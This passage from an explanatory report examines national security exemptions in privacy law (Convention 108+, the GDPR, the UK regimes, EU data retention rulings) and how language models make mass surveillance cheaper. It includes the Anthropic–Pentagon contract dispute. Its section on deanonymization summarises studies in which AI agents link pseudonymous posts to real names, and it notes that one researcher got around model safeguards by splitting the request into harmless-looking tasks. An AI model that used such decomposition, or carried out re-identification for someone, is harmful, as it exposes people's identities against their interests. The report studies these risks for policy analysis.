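# Government exemptions in privacy law and AI-enabled surveillance

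## What privacy law requires of governments and how exemptions work

Privacy and data protection laws regulate when organisations may collect information about identifiable people, what they may use it for, how long they may keep it, and what they must tell those people. Most of these laws apply to governments as well as companies, but most also contain exemptions, which are rules that release a government body from duties the law would otherwise impose. Exemptions usually cover security agencies, police forces and immigration authorities, which are also the parts of government with the most use for software that can find one face in footage from a city's cameras or search the records of a whole population.

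Privacy law originally responded to worries about government databases. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy, 2023), an overview written for Congress, reports that congressional committees counted more than 1.25 billion separate records on American residents in the federal data banks of the 1960s and 1970s. Congress passed the Act after the Watergate scandal and the exposure of the FBI's Counter Intelligence Program, a covert campaign against domestic political groups. The US Justice Department regards the Act's underlying principles as the basis of almost every other privacy law in the world.

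### The core duties

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) sets out the five main duties in privacy law. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) First, an organisation needs a legal basis for processing data, which is either the person's consent or some other ground in law. For a public body, that ground is usually a statute giving it a task. Second, purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for explicit, specified purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. Third, minimisation requires it to hold no more data than the purpose needs, and for no longer. Fourth, access rights allow people to ask whether an organisation holds data on them, to get a copy they can understand, and to have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased. Fifth, an independent regulator that takes no instructions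 from anyone must have the power to investigate and rule on violations.

Purpose limitation and minimisation are the principles hardest to reconcile with mass surveillance. An agency that pools tax, health and travel records to look for anything of interest is using each set for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Bulk collection, which means gathering data on many people without suspecting each of them, is hard to describe as "not excessive" (the treaty's phrase) unless the agency defines its purpose very broadly.

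Very little of this mentions AI, but the duties apply to AI systems that process personal data, just as they apply to organized paper files. Two of the treaty's individual rights come closer to addressing AI directly. People have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without a chance to give their views, and a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

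The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets a regulator ban a public body from using data in a particular way. But the regulation's preamble, in the copy published by the Polish regulator UODO, leaves each member state to decide whether and how far its regulator may fine public authorities, so a ministry may pay no fine for a breach that could cost a company millions.

### The main laws and the three tiers

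Six laws come up repeatedly in disputes about government surveillance:

- The GDPR is the EU's general regime, for companies and ordinary public bodies alike. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.
- The EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) sets looser rules for police and prosecutors, which each member state writes into national law.
- The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 holds the country's police and intelligence regimes in one statute and supplements the UK GDPR.
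- The US Privacy Act of 1974 governs how federal agencies keep and share records on individuals.
- India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers both companies and the state, but allows the central government to exempt state agencies by notification on grounds such as security and public order.
- Convention 108 (1981) is the Council of Europe's binding data protection treaty, open to states outside Europe too. Convention 108+ is its modernised text.

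European countries usually have three tiers of data protection rules. Ordinary public bodies follow the general rules. Police and prosecutors follow separate, looser rules for law enforcement. Intelligence agencies follow a more limited set of national rules, and EU law does not apply to their national security work.

The tier that applies can depend on the purpose of the processing as well as the body doing it. The UK intelligence regime covers only the intelligence services and anyone processing data for them, according to *Scope and key definitions* for intelligence processing, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. A police force doing national security work connected to law enforcement stays under the police rules. A hospital or council acting for national security stays under the general rules, with an exemption available.

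### Exclusions, exemptions, looser regimes and gaps

People tend to use "the national security exemption" for four different arrangements, which leave a person who wants to object in quite different positions.

A scope exclusion places an activity entirely outside a law, so none of the law's duties or regulators apply. The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who uses them. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, points out that the exclusion covers even practices the Act otherwise bans as an unacceptable risk, such as building face databases by scraping images from the internet. A challenger under such a law can argue only that the activity falls outside the exclusion, for example because it was really ordinary policing. Jurić thinks the EU's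 Court of Justice might read the exclusion narrowly. He also concludes that data protection law now affects security agencies' AI more directly than AI law does, though how far it applies to them is uncertain.

A qualified exemption in a law lifts a duty only where this is necessary for a stated purpose. Under Article 23 of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, for example, a member state may pass laws restricting people's rights for purposes such as national security, provided the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. People can then dispute how the exemption applies to a particular case, for instance by arguing that the agency could have answered a request without harming security.

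Agencies covered by a separate, looser regime, such as the Law Enforcement Directive, do not need to invoke an exemption. A police officer who does not tell a suspect about a file may be complying with the rules for police, and anyone challenging this has to show that the officer broke those weaker rules.

A gap exists where no law applied in the first place. The Privacy Act, as Stuessy notes, applies specifically to the federal government, so it doesn't cover a city police department's cameras. A person filmed by those cameras has no necessity test or exemption to contest under the Act, and unless state law or the constitution helps, only a legislature can fill the gap. A gap and a scope exclusion have much the same effect on the person being filmed, but an exclusion has wording that judges can interpret.

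### The exception clause in Convention 108

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108, has moved from one of these models towards another. The original text gave states two ways to limit their obligations. Under Article 3, a state could exclude kinds of files from the treaty's scope by filing a declaration that listed them. This had a small drawback for the state, which could not then insist that other states apply the treaty to the same kinds of files. Article 9 was a qualified exemption. It let a state depart from the duties on data quality, sensitive data and access if its law provided for this and the departure was "a necessary measure in a democratic society" for state security, public safety, the state's monetary interests or the suppression of crime.

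Convention 108+ drops these declarations. Once it is in force, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025), no state will be able to exclude national security, defence or policing from the treaty unilaterally. States will still be able to make exceptions to a closed list of duties under Article 11. The list covers fairness, transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limits, data breach reporting, the duty to inform people, and all the individual rights, including the two that concern automated decisions. Each exception must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate.

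Some duties apply under every exception. Processing must stay proportionate and have a legal basis, and biometric and other sensitive data need extra safeguards. The government body must keep data secure and be accountable for its compliance, and people must have a remedy.

For national security and defence, Article 11 also allows a state to remove the data protection regulator's powers to investigate, rule on violations, impose penalties and go to court. These activities must still be subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law, but another body can provide it. The clause does not name that body or list the powers it must have, so the strength of the oversight depends heavily on how "effective" is interpreted.

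The conditions are also less strict than they look. Under the Council of Europe guidelines, a "law" can be a decree or administrative directive rather than an act of parliament, provided it is public and detailed enough, and a state need not publish every safeguard on covert work. Wetzling and Dietrich (2021) had warned in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, written at the Council's invitation, that the treaty would fulfil its promise only if exceptions of this kind did not undermine it.

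France gave an early indication of how a government may read the clause when it ratified the protocol in 2023. Its declaration, reproduced on the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, states that French law exempts security and defence processing from breach notification and that this is a valid Article 11 exception. Exempting the whole category is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which an exception should attach to a specific processing operation.

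The new text is not yet in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's, in May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The UK, Ireland and the Netherlands signed in 2018, but the Treaty Database lists no ratification date for them. Norway, Estonia and a few others apply the new text provisionally. The 1981 treaty still governs all other parties, including through the opt-out declarations made under it.

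### One set of cameras, three operators

Suppose a British city's transport office puts up street cameras with face matching to measure how long journeys take. The software recognises the same face at two bus stops and records the time between the two sightings. Only the matching uses AI, but the duties under privacy law also cover the filming and storage.

Under the general regime, the office needs a lawful basis for processing personal data, and a further justification for handling biometric data because it identifies people by their faces. It can use the matches for little besides timing journeys. The scheme may well fail the data minimisation requirement, since ticket data would probably time journeys just as well. Passengers are entitled to know about the cameras, to see what the office holds on them and to object. The regulator can order the office to stop.

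The UK's national security exemption is qualified and narrow. The ICO's *National security and defence exemption* guide gives the example of a company that suspects some customers of making bombs and tells MI5, the domestic security service. If one of those customers asks for their data, the company must respond as normal and may leave out only the tip-off. An organisation cannot use the exemption to avoid embarrassment, or merely because the data relates to national security.

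If the police take over the cameras to look for wanted people, the change of purpose moves the data into the law-enforcement regime. The ICO's *Scope and key definitions* for police processing suggests that this change is often easiest to spot when a specialist team takes over. The police still need a lawful basis, a specified purpose and data that is not excessive, and they may match faces without consent only where that is strictly necessary. However, the general duty of transparency and the right to object no longer apply. The right of access still applies, but the police can refuse a request where an answer would damage an investigation.

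Since 2025 the police have also had a broader exemption under section 78A of the 2018 Act, which was added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO's *National security exemption* guidance explains that this section can lift most of the principles, obligations and rights where national security requires it. Before that, the police had only the restrictions built into particular rights and into the rules on reporting breaches.

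Last, when a security service takes the feed, it must by default follow a set of data protection principles, respect individual rights and report serious breaches. But section 110 of the Act, reproduced in *Part 4 Intelligence services processing* (2018), lifts nearly all of these requirements whenever exemption "is required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". According to the ICO, the exemption can cover all individual rights, breach reporting, some of the ICO's own powers and every principle except lawfulness. A minister can support the exemption by signing a national security certificate stating that it is required.

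An intelligence service using the exemption must still process data lawfully and, as the ICO notes, must still be able to show the regulator that it complies. The ICO may have little power to enforce that duty. An annex to its draft guidance on fines compares the three regimes and marks the general obligations of data controllers with a tick for ordinary bodies and police but a cross for the intelligence services. Separate law on investigatory powers also applies to the agencies. The UK government's own assessment, in its *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework*, is that British legislation provides "unprecedented independent oversight".

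A passenger could have seen her record and objected to it at the first stage, but by the last stage she may be unable to find out that it exists. Other countries would reach this result by different legal routes. In an EU state, the final handover would take the cameras outside EU data protection law. In an American city, the Privacy Act would never have covered the transport office or the local police.

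### What counts as a constraint

Courts, regulators and parliaments have often objected to government surveillance, and their objections can easily be mistaken for changes in practice. A decision is a constraint, in the strict sense, if the agency then stopped or narrowed the surveillance or deleted the data, and the change lasted.

In the police camera example, a regulator's report that finds the face matching unlawful is not a constraint if the force carries on regardless. If a court orders the force to stop but an appeal court suspends the order two weeks later, the cameras come back on during the appeal. The first ruling may be important law and may eventually be upheld, but so far people on that street are in the same position as before. A ruling is also not a constraint if parliament responds by passing a law to authorise the same cameras. There is a constraint if the force switches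 off the matching, deletes the stored faces and has not rebuilt the system years later.

The test undercounts in at least two ways. A report that changes nothing at first can provide evidence for a lawsuit that later leads to change. Lists of decisions also leave out programmes that an agency dropped on its own lawyers' advice before buying any cameras.

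## What counts as mass surveillance and what AI changes

When the police in the camera example look for a few wanted people, the software has to check the face of everyone who walks past. Most people would call that mass surveillance, but governments and their critics disagree about what else the term covers. Until someone settles what it covers, a promise not to carry out mass surveillance means little.

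A workable definition is that a government carries out mass surveillance when it systematically gathers or analyses information about a large number of people, without a reason to suspect each of them, in order to learn about individuals or pick some of them out. The purpose matters because a census also covers everyone, but normally only to produce statistics. Targeted surveillance starts from a particular person, phone or address that someone has a reason to watch. Even a police force that taps 500 phones is doing targeted surveillance if it has evidence against the owner of each. Searching a whole town's messages to find likely troublemakers is mass surveillance, even if the police run only one search.

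Bulk collection refers only to gathering data. The best-known American case is the National Security Agency's collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Edward Snowden exposed. The agency collected the phone numbers on both ends of Americans' calls and the times the calls began and ended. According to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, Congress first reformed the programme and then shut it down.

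It is less obvious whether the collection, the analysis or both must be large-scale. The definition above treats either as enough. If only collection counted, a government could search records that companies or other departments had already gathered and say it had surveilled nobody. If only analysis counted, an agency could store a whole country's call records and look up a few suspects' numbers, and that would not be mass surveillance, even though the agency could reconstruct anyone's past whenever it chose.

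This definition of mass surveillance also covers a tax office that checks every return for signs of fraud, which few people object to. So calling something mass surveillance doesn't establish that it is wrong or unlawful. An official might also object that data nobody reads harms nobody. That objection was stronger when reading was expensive, because stored records of millions of people were likely to stay unread.

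### From matching records to reading them

Security agencies combined databases long before the current generation of AI. Just Security describes how platforms such as Palantir's Gotham merged location, financial and other records to reveal a person's routines and associates. These platforms typically linked records through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories before the software could use it.

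Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make much of that preparation unnecessary. Suppose a nurse posts under a pseudonym on a gardening forum and, over three years, mentions her shifts, a move from Leeds, her bees and her anger about a hospital closure.

A model can read the posts as written and extract facts that might identify her, without anyone first creating a form with fields for details such as bees. It can then compare those facts with professional profiles and local news stories to link her forum account to her real name, even though the records share no identifier. It can also infer traits she never stated, such as how she votes. Once software has done this for every account on the forum, an official can ask about the population instead of about her. Just Security gives the example "Who is likely to take part in an ICE protest?", referring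 to the US immigration enforcement agency.

There is good evidence for the inference step, though it comes from models that are now old. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small open model on 3,511 users of a debating site who had stated their party, and on about 2,000 Reddit users labelled Republican or Democrat based on their standing in partisan forums. The models were scored with F1, which penalises both missed and false labels. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit users' posts about non-political subjects and 0.69 on the debating site. Posts about religion, economics and health revealed more about a user's politics than posts about sport, music and fashion.

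In an evenly split group, a model with a score of 0.80 puts roughly one person in five in the wrong party. That would be good enough for an advertiser, but an agency using the model to draw up a list of opponents would make many mistakes, and its analysts may not catch them. Just Security cites research in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%, and notes that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a true flag more than for acting on a false one.

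### Putting names to anonymous text

Researchers have tested the linking step most carefully. Du and colleagues' 2025 system, AutoProfiler, used AI agents to extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to identify the people. Studies in 2026 automated the identification too.

The first used interviews that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had released in December 2025 after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model pick out the 24 of 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A second model with web search looked for the publications. It found the right ones for six interviews, and Li confirmed the matches by hand. Some were single-authored theses, which identified the speaker. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than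 50 cents. Models have safeguards against requests like this, but Li got around them by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard".

Li's study shows that the attack is possible, but with only 24 interviews and no list of correct answers, it gives little evidence of how often the attack would work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) could check their results because they started with people who had never been anonymous. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, used a model to strip out names, links and handles, and gave an AI agent a summary of what was left. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67%).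 It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise generally declined to guess, so about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. This cost between $1 and $4 per person.

A second test by the same team comes closer to what a government might do with two large databases. The team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The software summarised each user's posts, shortlisted the 100 most similar candidates and used a stronger model to choose one and check it. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the people. An older statistical technique, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The share the software found fell slowly as the pool grew. The researchers extrapolate that with a million candidates it would find about 45% at a looser setting where 90% of matches are correct,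 though they call this kind of estimate coarse.

These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people who link their accounts to LinkedIn don't much mind being found and may reveal more than others do. People who write more are also easier to identify. When the team tried to match Reddit users across film forums, it correctly matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

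The newest study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), shows how much identification rates depend on whom the researchers choose. A model wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The best five of 15 model configurations identified 47–48% of these people. When the researchers tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some correct matches may have gone unverified, but most people also have less about them online than someone who volunteers for a public question-and-answer session. Unlike these researchers, an intelligence agency can search private records as well as the web.

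Removing names gave little protection. After Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Instructing the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it. An agency would write its own instructions anyway. Two of the five best configurations used models whose weights anyone can download, so their developers couldn't cut off a user who misused them.

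### The cost of reading everyone's file

A persistent investigator could have used everything in the nurse's posts. Lermen and colleagues similarly attribute their own results more to lower cost than to any skill that people lack.

Suppose a government holds files on 10 million people and wants someone to read each one and write a short assessment. At 30 minutes a file, this would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 analysts working 2,000 hours each. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, the total is $250 million.

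For the model, assume that each file holds 10,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which companies charge. That is about four ordinary web pages, or roughly what a person can read in half an hour. Assume also that the assessment runs to 500 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page, in November 2026, listed half-price rates for large jobs that can wait, which gives these totals:

| Who reads the files | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost for 10 million files |
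|---|---|---|
| 2,500 analysts for a year | n/a | $250 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (strongest model in general release) | $4 / $20 | $500,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $250,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheapest) | $0.05 / $0.25 | $6,250 |

AI would still cost far less than the analysts under different assumptions. Files ten times as long would raise the Opus bill to about $2 million. Sending an agent to search the web for each person, at the $1 to $4 that Lermen's team paid, would cost $10 million to $40 million. A government using its own secure computers would have costs that differ from the list price.

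*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates that labelling a month's video from 100 cameras by hand, about as many cameras as a small town has, would cost $630 million. It also concludes that most organisations can't afford to analyse video with AI models at large scale. That conclusion is based on the prices of older models, but analysing video still takes far more computing than analysing text.

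Even when AI makes reading cheap, people still have to check the results, because models make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million people are planning something illegal, and the model correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000, along with 999,000 innocent people. Checking all of those files at 30 minutes each would take about 250 analysts a full year. An agency that skipped the checks would be acting on a list in which fewer than one person in a hundred was planning something illegal.

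The labour that surveillance required used to limit its scale, without any law having to do so. During the Vietnam War, according to Just Security, the US Army's domestic intelligence programme used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. At that rate, keeping files on 10 million people would have taken 150,000 agents, and such a programme would have been hard to pay for or to hide. Rules written in that period could concentrate on how the government obtained information, since it could study only a small part of what it had. The purpose limitation and minimisation duties do restrict what the government does with information after obtaining it, so the exemptions from them are more important now.

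### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the meaning of "mass surveillance" became a practical question for the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the department asked Anthropic that autumn to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include similar wording in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February.

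The Pentagon considers the ban unnecessary. Its chief technology officer said that the law and the department's own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since the ban would let an unelected company help decide what the armed forces may do within the law. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "completely reasonable" for the department to insist on deciding how it uses its own tools, so long as it obeys the law, though he also thought the lack of clear rules bred distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, said existing policy was sufficient and attributed the dispute mostly to personalities and politics.

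Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that some AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up. His main example was that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

The two sides seem to agree that mass surveillance of Americans is unacceptable, but differ over what counts as mass surveillance. According to Just Security, the government doesn't count its purchases of commercial data or its foreign intelligence programmes, although those programmes also sweep up Americans' communications. Under the definition given earlier, it doesn't matter how an agency got the data. Using Claude to summarise a lawfully bought file on one suspected spy would be targeted surveillance, while using it to search millions of phones' location records and list everyone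 who had attended a rally would be mass surveillance, whether or not the Pentagon bought the records legally.

So "any lawful use" would permit at least some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid, and the Pentagon's assurance holds only under its own narrower definition of mass surveillance. A company's ban on mass surveillance has the same weakness if the contract doesn't define the term. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but Axios reported that the agreement doesn't explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data.

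The court cases have not resolved this, because they concern how the government treated a supplier. After the refusal, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the department itself and by its contractors on Pentagon work. It relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation made under one of those laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

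On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the statute covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

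Even if Anthropic won completely, its clause could only keep its own model out of a surveillance programme. The clause couldn't limit what data the Pentagon buys or what it analyses with another company's model, and by May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers.

### What the public knows about intelligence agencies' AI

Showing what the models can do is much easier than showing what agencies do with them. The re-identification studies, which researchers conducted mainly with public data, are evidence only that re-identification is feasible.

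Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on the UK, is the most recent attempt to document how agencies actually use AI. The London-based campaign group concludes that agencies "appear to be using AI in many ways", including to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It believes the tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements and identify targets. The wording is hedged because the evidence consists of leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. The group also advocates tighter rules.

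Some of that evidence is fairly solid. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the UK government allocated a further £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology. This evidence shows adoption and spending, but not whose data the systems process, how many people they cover or how often they are wrong.

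Writing from in and around the intelligence profession suggests that agencies want AI for analysis, where labour used to limit them. *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* (Bellaby, 2024) describes AI as an important solution to the intelligence community's data bottleneck. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, observes that work on improving intelligence with AI has concentrated on analysis.

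Outside inspectors rarely publish official accounts of how intelligence agencies use AI. In New Zealand, Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies use AI or plan to, and published an unclassified summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, in June 2026.

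## When national security falls outside privacy law altogether

Outsiders know little about how intelligence agencies use AI, and these agencies are also the bodies most likely to fall completely outside privacy law. In the EU, this starts with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

That sentence divides power between the EU and its member states. It does not by itself release anyone from a privacy duty, but the drafters of later laws based exclusions on it. The Council of Europe wrote a similar exclusion into its 2024 convention on AI.

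| Text | What falls outside | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on European Union, Article 4(2) | Nothing directly | EU laws, unless they contain an exclusion |
| GDPR, Article 2(2) | Processing in any activity "outside the scope of Union law", for which the preamble gives national security as an example | National law, the European Convention on Human Rights, Convention 108 |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Data protection law, as far as its own scope reaches |
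| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3(2) | Activities that protect a state's national security interests, if the state so chooses | International human rights law and respect for democratic institutions |

The GDPR's national security exclusion depends on both who is acting and why, while the AI Act's applies no matter who is acting. Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 did not change this. But Article 2 of the Act leaves the GDPR and the EU's rules on confidential communications in force, so an AI system can be exempt from the AI Act and still have to comply with data protection law.

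The AI convention is looser in form, since it allows states to exclude national security but doesn't require them to. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) finds the clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no such exclusion.

### Telecoms companies and the 2020 rulings

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) worked out the limits of the exclusion in a long dispute over traffic and location data, the phone and internet records that show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to store these records for everyone. The court struck it down in 2014, and in 2016 ruled that member states could not impose blanket storage through their own laws either.

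Several governments replied that a law made for national security was outside the court's authority, even if it imposed duties on companies. The court rejected this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International*, brought by the campaign group of that name, concerned British rules under which telecoms companies passed data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, combined challenges to French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. Both cases were mainly about data collection rather than AI, though *La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with automated analysis.

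The court held that EU law covers any national law obliging private operators to keep data or hand it over, even if the law's only purpose is national security. When a state intercepts communications directly and imposes no processing duties on a company, EU privacy law does not apply. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern the interception instead.

The court relied on the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications. Article 15(1) lets states restrict that confidentiality under certain conditions, for purposes that include national security. The court reasoned that those conditions would be pointless if every national security law fell outside the directive.

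In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) welcome the result but, like the governments, are unconvinced by the reasoning, which they call circular. The court had earlier described laws made under Article 15(1) as concerning activities characteristic of states, but then held that they could not count as state activities because companies had to carry them out. It had also once treated companies' storage of data as a commercial matter separate from police use, but later decided that EU law covers both.

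These laws fall within EU law, which restricts them without banning them outright. The court's summary, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), sets out the limits. States may not require companies to send everyone's data to the agencies, or to store everyone's data as a standing precaution. But a state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time, and may renew the order if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision. To fight serious crime, a state may order the storage of traffic and location data only for particular groups of people or areas.

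### Automated analysis of everyone's traffic

French law also allowed the government to make providers run automated analysis across their users' traffic, looking for patterns that might indicate terrorism. The court accepted this only in the same kind of national security emergency, and under conditions listed in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a European Parliament briefing (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). The analysis must be limited in time and open to effective review, and the authority must publish general information about it. The models and criteria must be set in advance, specific, reliable, non-discriminatory and regularly re-examined, and they must not rest on sensitive data alone. A person must check every positive result.

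Mildebrath and González Vidal take "set in advance" to exclude self-learning systems. It is unclear whether that would exclude a large language model. Its weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so it isn't learning, but nobody can write down the criteria it uses to flag one subscriber and not another. The duty to check every result could matter more in practice. In the earlier example of 10 million files, it would occupy about 250 analysts for a year.

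These conditions apply when a law orders a company to do the analysis. If an agency runs the same software on traffic it has intercepted itself, EU law imposes none of them.

### What member states did next

The court later tightened the rules, holding that authorities may use stored data only for the purpose that justified keeping it or for a more important one. Police therefore may not search records kept for national security to solve ordinary crimes. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), a case about online piracy, the full court loosened the rules by letting states require blanket storage of internet protocol (IP) addresses even for minor offences. Companies must keep different kinds of data strictly separate so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's private life. Scholars disagree over whether this was a reversal or a narrow decision about piracy.

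A pending Belgian case may settle that. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, proposed in a non-binding opinion extending the 2024 approach to all traffic and location data (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). He would allow blanket storage if companies kept the categories of data apart and stored only what was strictly necessary. But he found several parts of Belgium's 2022 law unlawful, partly because it didn't require that separation and let companies decide some of what they kept. Berthélémy and Lund, writing for two digital rights groups, fear that the opinion clears the way for a new EU data storage law (*Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, 2026).

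The table shows where six countries stood in 2026 and whether each country's outcome meets the strict test of a constraint. Most of it comes from Mildebrath and González Vidal, and all of it concerns data storage, not the analysis of data by AI.

| Country | Position on storing everyone's records | Constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The blanket duty no longer operates, because of the EU rulings. The government has proposed storing IP addresses for three months. | Yes, so far |
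| Portugal | Companies may keep traffic and location data only where strictly necessary and with a judge's prior approval. | Yes, on paper |
| Ireland | The High Court can order up to 12 months' storage of phone and internet metadata for national security. | Partly, since an order can cover everyone |
| Belgium | Two laws fell after EU rulings. Parliament passed a third in 2022. | No |
| France | Blanket storage continues on national security grounds. | No |
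| Italy | Storage of records for organised crime and terrorism cases lasts six years in effect. | No |

France shows how a state can obey the wording of the 2020 rule while avoiding most of its effect. According to research that Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, French authorities have continuously declared a threat to national security since 1994, so the emergency that permits blanket storage has not ended. The Council of State and the Court of Cassation, France's highest courts for such matters, accepted this, though lawyers still dispute whether it complies with EU law. France also appears to let investigators freeze records kept for national security and then use them in criminal cases.

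Belgium's 2022 law instead targets data storage by area, as the court suggested, but Berthélémy and Lund report that its criteria cover almost the whole country. The Belgian Constitutional Court still upheld that part of the law in 2024.

Individuals can also win in court. A Prague court found the Czech state's blanket collection illegal in a case brought by the journalist Jan Cibulka, according to the *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, a list kept by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The case took more than four years, and a judgment in one journalist's favour doesn't by itself end the collection of other people's records.

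There is limited evidence that blanket storage helps police. In a study the European Commission commissioned in 2020, police could not give reliable figures for how often the records had decided a case. A 2026 study of 11 member states, described by Mildebrath and González Vidal, found that crime fell a year or more after a storage law took effect, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police arrested more offenders.

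At a meeting in May 2025, the Council of the EU recorded that the vast majority of governments were in favour of a new EU law on data storage, or at least open to one. They would also like the law to exclude storage for national security, which would restore much of what they lost in 2020. The Commission had planned to finish its impact assessment by March 2026, but EPRS (2026), another briefing from the Parliament's research service, noted that the results were still unpublished.

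### Three ways to get the same records

Suppose an intelligence agency in an EU country wants the phone records of everyone in a port city so that its software can search them for smuggling networks run by a hostile state.

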